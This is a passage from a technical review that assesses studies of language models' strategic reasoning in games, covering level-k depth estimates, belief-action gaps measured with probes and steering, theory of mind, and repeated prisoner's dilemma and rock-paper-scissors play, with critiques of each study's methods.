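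Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but its errors were consistent. Beyond level 4 it stopped one level short, and 91% to 100% of its answers were within one level of the target. To find out why, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the chain of actions that each model wrote in its reasoning, and then they checked every step. Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but its chain had the wrong number of steps. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the full chain is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, and the correct reply is 58. A chain one step shorter ends at 62 and gives a reply of 60. Counting the opening 70 as level 1 would produce this error.

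The errors begin when the prompt switches from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of greater depth. Sonnet may have misread what "Level 5" meant, in which case its low scores are weak evidence of how deeply it can reason.

### When the model must infer the level from past moves

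When the models had only past moves to go on, their accuracy fell from between 49% and 88% to under 3% in the Nash demand game, and to between 10% and 18% in the all-pay auction. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's reasoning depth than at working from a stated one.

The way the past moves were generated weakens that conclusion. The 30 moves came from the quantal response formula, applied to rescaled payoffs with λ set to 1, 3 or 10. Even at λ = 10, the opponent often departs from the action for its level, but the answer counted as correct is still the best response to an opponent who never does. The best response to the opponent's actual play can be a very different action.

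A level-1 opponent in the Nash demand game should demand 19, but by the formula with λ = 10, it does so only 41% of the time. It demands 18 in 24% of moves, 17 in 14%, and mostly smaller amounts in the rest. The answer counted as correct is 18, the best response to 19. But a demand of 18 is almost never profitable unless the opponent demands 19, so it earns about 5.9 on average against this opponent, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. A model that chose the most profitable reply to the moves it had seen would therefore appear to reason three levels too deep.

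The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the all-pay auction. A level-1 opponent bids 1 in 67% of moves, 2 in 22% and 3 in 7%. A bid of 2, which counts as correct, earns about 7.4 on average, while a bid of 3 earns about 8.1. Between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' bids were within one level of the target, which is consistent with the models allowing for the noise. In the modified 11–20 game, the bonus of 24 is so large that a level-1 opponent chooses 68 about 96% of the time. The correct answer is therefore also the most profitable, and the models chose it.

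Zhang and Sarkar report a failure in that game at target depth 10, where the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials instead of 50, which counts as correct. They describe this as falling back to the level-0 action. But the level-9 opponent chooses 52 in only about 76% of moves, so choosing 50 earns about 68.3 on average, while choosing 70 guarantees 70. At target depth 1 the past moves are completely random, and the action that counts as correct isn't the best reply to random play in any of the four games.

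So the low scores don't show that the models misjudged their opponents. They also don't show that the models played well, because a model could have missed the target for other reasons. The models' average earnings against each opponent would help settle this, but Zhang and Sarkar report only accuracy and the reasoning depths implied by the models' actions and stated beliefs.

They also looked for sentences in which a model wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice, for example that the opponent expected the model to pick a certain number. The prompt with past moves contained no hint of this, so the idea had to come from the model. The figures below cover all three noise settings.

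| Model | Replies with such a sentence | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% |

Every model was more accurate when it reasoned explicitly about the opponent's expectations. Zhang and Sarkar say that this reasoning improves performance, but they didn't test this by instructing models to reason this way and comparing the results. The effect is plausible because nine of the ten opponents respond to an expectation. However, models may reason this way mainly when the past moves are clear enough to suggest it, and clear moves also make the answer easier to find. Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way least often, yet its overall accuracy works out to about 21%, compared with 17% to 18% for the others. This goes against Zhang and Sarkar's claim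 that the better models reason this way more often.

### How deep models go without instructions

Earlier researchers did not tell the models their opponent's level, and estimated the models' depth of reasoning from their choices. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, by Kader and Lee, is the oldest of these studies and covers models from 2023 to 2025. One of its games is the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a level 1 player picks 33.3, a level 2 player picks 22.2, and players at higher levels pick numbers closer to the equilibrium of 0.

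In the study's guessing game, two players each try to match a multiple of the other's guess, with different multiples and permitted ranges. Kader and Lee collected 100 sets of answers from each language model and estimated τ, the average level of reasoning in the cognitive hierarchy model.

| Model | Two thirds, 11 players | Four thirds, 11 players | Two thirds, 2 players | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
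| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 |

Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning emerged with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models do mostly score higher. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reach the guessing game because they almost always failed to name the best response, even when the prompt gave the other player's guess.

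The individual estimates are less reliable. When the target is four thirds of the average, the same reasoning raises the guess to 66.7, then 88.9, and eventually the maximum of 100. In this version, the estimates fall to zero for every model except o1-preview. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had learned from texts in which the numbers go down, so their high scores in the standard game may partly reflect recall. But people also scored only 0.36 in this version, so recall may not be the whole explanation.

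With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so a player can choose 0 without predicting anything. The 7.09 for o1-preview therefore doesn't demonstrate seven steps of reasoning. Some of the estimates are also very imprecise, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 4.00, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 4.23. A single Poisson distribution also fits badly when answers cluster at both low and high levels, which is why Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got a τ of only 1 in the 11–20 game although it ranked highest under the level-k model.

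*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used matrix games. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played each other for 30 rounds in four classic games and eleven random ones. They had to answer with only a number. Their average reasoning level ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under the level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 under the cognitive hierarchy model. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first under one of these two models and third under the other.

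Liu and colleagues allowed for levels 0 to 3 because adding level 4 barely improved the fit. They take this as a finding about language models, but it may result from the games they used. A player with two actions can't take a different one at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. They also found that the predicted play at levels 3 and 4 was almost identical, so the data would not have shown it if a model reasoned more deeply.

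When Liu and colleagues added the history of play to the prompt, the level-k averages rose to between 1.03 and 1.54. But a model that has seen what its opponent does can respond to that directly, so its choices will look higher-level even if it carries out no extra steps of reasoning. Letting each model consult another copy of itself as an adviser lowered the level-k estimate for five of the six models.

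*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, in which 22 models played 13 games 30 times each. The paper combines Poisson-distributed levels with the logit formula and sets λ = γk, so that players at higher levels also choose more precisely. It then fits τ and γ to each model's choices in each game. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest, with τ above 4 in several games, but no model led in every game. For o1-preview, the estimated τ ranged from 4.74 in a competitive game to 0.07 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

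Estimating γ alongside τ should in principle prevent careless choices from being mistaken for shallow reasoning. But γ, like λ, depends on the scale of the payoffs. GPT-4o's γ in the competitive game dropped from 1.49 to 0.60 when the payoffs roughly doubled, and rose to 4.08 when they shrank to between a fifth and a third of their original values. Jia and colleagues recognise this and compare models by τ instead.

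But τ has no meaning when γ is zero, because every λ is then zero too, players at every level choose at random, and any value of τ fits the data equally well. The fitted γ is often zero. In one game six models share the top score of 4.225, and for at least three of them (o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus) γ is 0.000 and the fit is no better than chance. For GLM-4, γ is zero in 12 of the 13 games. Jia and colleagues also report that asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its τ in the competitive game from 1.13 to 4.26, but the 1.13 is meaningless because γ was zero there too.

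Other figures are inconsistent with each other. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, o1-preview has a τ of 0.143, which would put 87% of players at level 0, choosing at random. Yet the reported fit is almost perfect, which is impossible with so many random choices. The rows for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also appear to be swapped in the tables of γ and fit. As printed, R1 shares the highest τ in the basic cooperation game but has a γ of zero.

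Jia and colleagues also read the reasoning text of the three leading models. o1-preview, which had the highest τ in the competitive game, applied the maximin rule in nearly every chain they collected from it. This rule compares only the worst payoff of each action, so it requires no prediction of what the opponent wants or expects. DeepSeek-R1 started by considering what the other player would probably choose in its own interest, but its τ in the same game was 0.075.

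## How beliefs about an opponent turn into actions

A player can predict an opponent correctly and still choose the wrong action, because it must also work out which action is best given that prediction. Suppose a model thinks its opponent will play A 70% of the time in the game below, shown with only the model's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 8 | 2 |
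| Model plays B | 4 | 6 |

Playing A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points on average, and playing B earns 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6. In general, if b(x) is the believed probability that the opponent plays x, and u(a, x) is what action a then earns, the best response to the belief is the action with the highest value of

Σ_x b(x) u(a, x).

Suppose two players score only when they choose the same option, and the opponent is going to choose A. A model might predict this correctly and still choose B, which is a failure to act on its belief. Another model might choose B because it wrongly expects the opponent to choose B, so its mistake is in the prediction. Because both models choose B, an observer can't tell from their moves which mistake each one made.

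### Measuring the two steps

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate what an agent loses because it lacks information from what it loses by not using the information it has. In the game above, a model that knew the opponent's next move could earn 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4 points on average. With only the 70% belief, it can earn at most 6.2 on average, so it loses 1.2 points to missing information. If it then plays B, it earns an average of 4.6, and the further 1.6 points it loses by not acting on its belief are the belief-action gap.

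Okcu and colleagues developed the method for an agent that moves around a small grid, where they had to estimate how much the agent valued each position. Matrix games are simpler in this respect because the prompt gives the payoffs, but it is difficult to find out what the model believes.

The obvious way is to ask. But a model may give an answer that has little to do with whatever produces its moves. Researchers therefore also use linear probes, which read information from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from the text at each layer. If h is one such list, taken just before the model answers, a probe computes

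softmax(Wh + c),

where softmax turns the results into probabilities. The researchers fit W and c on games where they know the right answer, leaving the language model itself unchanged, and then test the probe on new games.

### Probed and stated beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

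- In repeated matrix games with two actions, the opponent mixed its actions with fixed probabilities that the model couldn't see.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest remaining card won.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word, while the fourth, the chameleon, knows only a list of 16 candidates. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word.

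The researchers tried to recover five things: the opponent's mix of moves, the equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. Probed beliefs were more accurate than the model's stated beliefs for all of these except the secret word. For the secret word, the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the activations with the model's own representation of each candidate word.

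The comparison gives the probes an advantage. For the matrix games, the researchers trained the probes on about 2,600 games with the correct answers, while the models had to answer without examples or written reasoning. A probe can learn to correct a model's consistent mistakes, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from this training.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the beliefs changed correctly as evidence came in. In one example, the opponent is either type 1, which plays A 28% of the time, or type 2, which plays A 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of type 1 by 0.28 / 0.63 = 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 0.72 / 0.37 = 1.95, regardless of the round. The researchers correlated the actual changes in belief with the correct ones on a log scale.

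For probed beliefs, this correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's updates were about the right size at first and later became too small. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than probed beliefs at the start, and followed it even less closely later. Some of this drift may be harmless, since a player already fairly sure of the opponent's type will often choose the same action after a small update as after a large one.

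### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe shows that information can be extracted from the model's activations, but the model may never use that information to choose its move. The probe might even infer the information itself, by combining facts that the model merely copied from the prompt.

To test this second possibility, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the facts in the prompt, including the payoffs, past moves and round number. For Llama 3.1 70B, this predictor did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's mix, which is close to a simple count of past moves. But it was no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probe was well above chance on both. The model must therefore have done some of the computation needed to find the equilibrium and the opponent's type.

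That control doesn't show that the model's choice depends on the result. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model chooses. For example, they pushed the activations towards the pattern for a stronger opposing card and checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really held one.

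Steering worked in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%. Its success rate was near chance in poker for gpt-oss and in The Chameleon, although the secret-word direction used in The Chameleon was poor to begin with. The matrix-game result is evidence that the probed directions have some effect on the model's choice. The weak results elsewhere are harder to interpret, because the model may also represent the same belief in a form that the steering did not change.

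### Why the models left points on the table

In the matrix games, the researchers calculated the best response to each probed belief and compared its average payoff with that of the model's own choices, without changing anything inside the model. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's mix of moves.

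The 95% figure counts any gain, however small. A model that gives the worse action even a 1% chance falls short of the best response, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's payoffs were only 34.4% of the way from random play to perfect play. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models had good beliefs but failed to turn them into actions.

But in half of these games, a player doesn't need any belief about the opponent. The payoffs were independent random numbers from 0 to 10, so A is better than B against both of the opponent's actions in a quarter of the games, and B is better against both in another quarter. A player who took this dominant action when there was one, and tossed a coin otherwise, would get more than half the way to perfect play. Llama did worse than that, so much of its loss must come from not comparing its own payoffs properly.

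One reason was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first, so the order of the options did not cause the preference.

Writing the probed belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the calculation.

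The researchers also found that how often a model chose the best response did not depend on how accurately a probe could identify the opponent's type. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time when the prompt listed each type's strategy. Probe accuracy was lowest, and sometimes near chance, when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies. Yet with the payoff-only prompt, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than when the prompt listed the strategies.

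Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the past moves and payoffs, but there may be a simpler explanation. The types' payoffs come from zero-sum games, in which both of the model's actions are equally good against an opponent who mixes as the equilibrium requires. In the prompt's example, a type-1 opponent would play A about half the time, and either reply would earn about 6.4 points. A high rate of best responses in such games is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

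### The gap in newer models

Outsiders can't access the activations of commercial models, so Sobotka and colleagues could only ask those models for their beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without reasoning, was much better than the open models at acting on its stated beliefs. Switching to the best response to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of the two-action games.

The figure rose to 28.1% when each player had three actions, which fits the point about dominant actions. One action is best against every opposing move in half of random two-action games but in only one in nine random three-action games, so GPT-5.4 mini had to rely on its beliefs far more often in the larger games and made more mistakes.

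It was also biased towards one letter, this time B. The bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs also drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly. The researchers did not report the payoff comparison for these two models, so it is still unclear how large the gap between beliefs and actions is in reasoning models.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

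Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models test only literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do. They do not test functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent.

The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is how many fewer points per round a player scores than the best possible play would, so random play has a regret of 1. The last column shows what the player's regret would have been if it had responded correctly to its own predictions.

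| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its partner's move in more than 90% of rounds but played little better than at random. Riemer and colleagues then gave the newer Llama 3 70B the payoffs and its partner's actual next move, so a failure to predict couldn't explain poor play. Its regret was still 0.238, almost three times that of the learning program, which had to learn both the payoffs and the partner's moves.

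These are old models, released in 2023 (Llama 2 and Mixtral) and 2024 (Llama 3). The DeepSeek model, an early reasoning model from 2025, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly while often mispredicting its partner. The predictions came from a separate prompt, so they may not match what the model worked out while choosing its move. The DeepSeek model's skill was also limited, with a regret of 0.906 in rock-paper-scissors against a partner that used a tit-for-tat strategy instead of a fixed move.

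Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model might predict well but act badly. It may lack the necessary ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the other agent's beliefs without using them to choose an action.

Story questions provide evidence for the second explanation. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 8B recognised what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model must have been making a consistent mistake. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%, which would not have happened if the model had lacked the ability altogether. However, this was a small model predicting someone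 else's behaviour, which is easier than choosing a move of its own.

Van Duijn and colleagues call for testing the third explanation with an experiment that changes a model's represented beliefs while it plays a game, and they know of none. The steering tests by Sobotka and colleagues come close, and their mixed results suggest a weak connection between belief and action, at least in older models that answer without reasoning.

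### A direction that controls cooperation

The wording of an action can also compete with what the model knows about its opponent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, whose larger models nearly always cooperated with copies of themselves when the action was called "cooperate" and they answered without reasoning, looked for the cause inside the small model, Llama-3-8B. A probe could tell from every layer, with perfect accuracy, which history of play the prompt contained. This was an easy task because the opponent had made the same move in every round. Switching off the five attention heads that focused most on the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 0.041. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another.)

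The researchers then found a direction in the activations that controlled the choice. By fixing how far the activations at layer 22 pointed in this direction, they could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 0.925 while the model still wrote fluent text. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a probe can give.

The direction's meaning is less certain. Repeating the extraction method on three new sets of prompts produced three nearly identical directions, but these were almost unrelated to the original and had little effect on the model's choice. In the stag hunt, pushing the activations in the "cooperative" direction made the model choose Hare, the uncooperative action. So the direction can control the model's choice without representing cooperation in general.

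Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also disclose that their original prompt stated the equilibrium, so a model that defected might simply have been following the text. But removing the statement barely changed the models' play or the small model's late shift towards cooperation, so the statement doesn't explain their main result. Their internal measurements are still only a rough guide to what happened during the games, because the prompts used for them lacked the usual chat formatting.

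Their comparison across models has a more serious problem. They read the probability of cooperation from the final layer and obtained 0.393 for Llama-3-8B, 0.589 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.821 for Llama-3-70B. They report that this ranking matches how much the models cooperated when reasoning step by step, but they mistook Llama-3-70B's score of 0.00 for full cooperation. Their measure of distance from equilibrium is 0 for constant defection and 2 for constant cooperation, so the model with the most cooperative internal reading defected most consistently. Written reasoning evidently changed its choice in a way that this reading did not capture.

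### Whether the chain of thought explains the action

If reasoning changes what a model does, its text might reveal how the model got from a belief to an action. The text could instead justify a choice the model had already made. Das and Dube (2026) tested this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model that played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

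The model faced five kinds of opponent. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random. The fourth played tit for tat, and the fifth cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. The prompt did not name the game or the opponent's strategy, and it included only the last ten rounds.

Das and Dube cut off the model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked it which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. The model's belief typically settled 40% of the way through the chain of thought against an opponent that always cooperated, and 88% of the way through against tit for tat, which is harder to recognise. Its choice of action typically settled only at 98%. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse.

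This is evidence against the idea that the model decides first and then writes a justification, but it is weaker evidence that the belief causes the action. The model usually reviewed the history first, then identified the opponent and calculated payoffs, so its belief would tend to settle before its move anyway. Das and Dube also removed individual sentences from the reasoning, which changed the model's predictions of the text that followed. This shows that later reasoning depends on earlier reasoning, but it doesn't directly measure the effect on the final move.

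The model didn't always need to recognise its opponent to choose the best action. It correctly identified the random opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best action an average probability of 0.87, because defecting is the best reply to random play and the model tended to defect when unsure. The same habit hurt it against tit for tat. Once both players had defected for several rounds, the model increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects, and kept defecting.

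In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had given the right one earlier in its reasoning. Das and Dube see this as the model abandoning a correct belief. But the model's guess was read after every sentence, so a guess that kept changing would often be right at some point by chance. Also, after ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt is the same whether the opponent plays tit for tat or always defects, so the model could not tell which by reasoning alone. It would have to cooperate once and see how the opponent responded.

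## Adapting to an opponent and being unpredictable over repeated rounds

Repetition lets players learn from earlier rounds and build a reputation, which gives them a reason to give up points now. For example, a player might cooperate once to see how a defecting opponent responds. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier, this earns 1 point less than defecting in that round, and the player can only gain from it overall if enough rounds remain. But the opponent can learn too, so in a game like rock-paper-scissors a player must also avoid becoming predictable.

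### Knowing when the game will end

Suppose both players of a prisoner's dilemma know that round ten is the last. Nothing they do in it can affect later play, so both should defect, as in a single round. That means cooperating in round nine can't win cooperation in round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

The argument fails if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting throughout earns T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

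δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is one half.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested whether models respond to δ, the probability that the game continues after each round. They told six models either this probability or the number of rounds. With their payoffs, the threshold for δ is 35/65, or about 0.54. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

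| Model | Told there is one round | Told δ = 0 | Told δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The first two columns describe the same game, because a game that continues with probability zero always ends after one round. But the two Claude models cooperated far more when the prompt mentioned continuation. Raising the continuation probability δ from 0 to 0.75 makes mutual cooperation sustainable, but it changed no model's cooperation rate by more than 11 percentage points. In the original experiment, people's rate rose from 9% to 38%. The one-round figures come from only 32 choices per model, but the difference between the first two columns for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is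 too large to be chance.

### Forgiving and taking turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models, all now very old, play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The strongest, GPT-4, earned 85% of the total it could have earned if both players had played in its favour.

In one of the two games that Akata and colleagues examined closely, a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a program that defected once and then cooperated in every remaining round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The researchers call this unforgiving, but it was also the most profitable reply to a program that never retaliates. Defecting earned GPT-4 10 points in each of the last nine rounds, for a total of 90, while cooperating would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 the program's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds.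 It started cooperating again after the defection when they added to the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes.

GPT-4's play in the other game, Battle of the Sexes, is harder to defend. Two players choose between football and ballet, and they score only if they choose the same option. One prefers football and the other ballet, and a match earns 10 points for the player who prefers that option and 7 for the other player. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers had GPT-4 play against a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and earned 50 points over ten rounds, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

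When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when observing the game as an outsider. This is another case of a correct prediction that didn't lead to the right action. Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved its coordination, including with human partners.

*FAIRGAME* (2025) reports better results for somewhat newer models in the same game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the last round and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. The models that coordinated may not have taken turns, because two players also coordinate if one always gives in.

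### Playing styles in evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which successful strategies gained copies. Most started with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and the number of copies of each strategy was then multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average. A strategy that scored 20% above average grew by about 44% before rounding.

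The prompt gave the probability that the match would end after each round. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, mutual cooperation is sustainable when that probability is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves at these three settings, which fits the theory well. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves, so its cooperation was highest at the setting where mutual cooperation is not sustainable.

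At 75%, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. Their average scores per move were nearly the same (2.17 and 2.21), probably because GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, when many players still cooperated, while Gemini's includes later phases in which defectors earned 1 point from each other.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round, and called the result its strategic fingerprint. The table compares the models' fingerprints in matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round with the rules of four classic programs. C means cooperate and D means defect. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.

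| Previous round | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | C | C | C | 99% | 99% |
| Only the opponent defected | C | D | D | D | 3% | 16% |
| Only this player defected | C | C | D | D | 20% | 33% |
| Both defected | C | D | C | D | 8% | 9% |

Both models play most like grim trigger, and differ mainly in how often they return to cooperation after a round in which only one player defected. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than the other model at every setting, so the difference in style is probably real for these models and this prompt.

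Players with different rules can have the same fingerprint, because it accounts for only the previous round and averages over very different opponents. We therefore can't tell from a fingerprint why a model plays as it does. The researchers ran each condition once, and the two models may also have used different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Some entries are based on very few moves. For example, GPT-4o mini's 17% forgiveness rate in the 75% tournament appears to be one case out of six.

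In the last tournament, three language models played mostly against each other, and all cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that Gemini recognised its opponents were more than simple programs. But a player with a fixed rule, such as tit for tat, also cooperates more when its opponents are cooperative. Gemini did become more forgiving. After rounds in which it alone had cooperated, it cooperated again 9% of the time, up from 3%, but this is a small change in a single run.

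### Putting a name to a strategy

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify models' strategies automatically. They trained a classifier on games played by four programs: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. It identified the program correctly about 94% of the time, even when 5% of the moves were random errors. They then applied it to ten-round games played by language models and kept only labels with more than 90% confidence.

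"Win-stay, lose-shift" was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was "always cooperate" (31.7%), and Mistral Large's was "tit for tat" (29.9%).

These shares are hard to interpret because different strategies often produce the same moves. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, each could be following always cooperate, tit for tat, or win-stay lose-shift. Huynh and colleagues assign every label that fits, so that one game counts towards three strategies. Their list omits grim trigger, the strategy that Gemini and GPT-4o mini most resembled, so the classifier would have to label a player using it as something else. In their conclusion, they also describe Llama as often defecting constantly, which contradicts their figures.

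The same researchers looked for last-round effects in a public goods game. Each of three players either keeps 10 points or puts them in a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divides equally. Even at 2.9, a player gets back only 9.7 of the 10 points contributed, so each player always does better by keeping them. The models knew there were ten rounds. About 40% to 60% contributed at first, and by the end most had stopped. The models may have reasoned back from the last round, but contributions were already falling in the early rounds, so they may instead have been reacting to others who contributed nothing.

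### How a predictable player loses

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. At 1 point per win and −1 per loss, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points a round, or 10 points over 40 rounds.

The opponent has to notice the bias first, which takes time because even an unbiased player has about a one-in-five chance of playing rock at least five times in ten rounds. Once the opponent settles on paper, the first player can switch to scissors and win every round.

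Playing each move equally often doesn't make a player unpredictable. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each a third of the time, but loses every round once an opponent spots the cycle. To learn an opponent's pattern, a player therefore has to look at the order of the moves as well as their frequency.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with two programs that followed a pattern 80% of the time after a win or a loss. After a win, one program repeated its move, while the other switched to the move that its last one beats. In 50 rounds against the repeating program, the six models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost. Against the switching program, they lost 6.4 more than they won.

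A single habit could produce both results. After a loss, many of the models chose the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, often more than 60% of the time. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would play scissors next. It would win if the program repeated paper and lose if the program switched to rock. So the good result against the repeating program isn't evidence that the models had learned its pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 20 more rounds than it won against the switching program, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out slightly ahead. Each model played each program only three times.

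### Learning from an opponent's moves

GPT-5 did much better against a different set of opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2. In the theory behind these algorithms, a level-0 player follows the frequencies of its own past moves, and each higher level responds to the one below. Participants played 40 rounds against each opponent. For the models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z.

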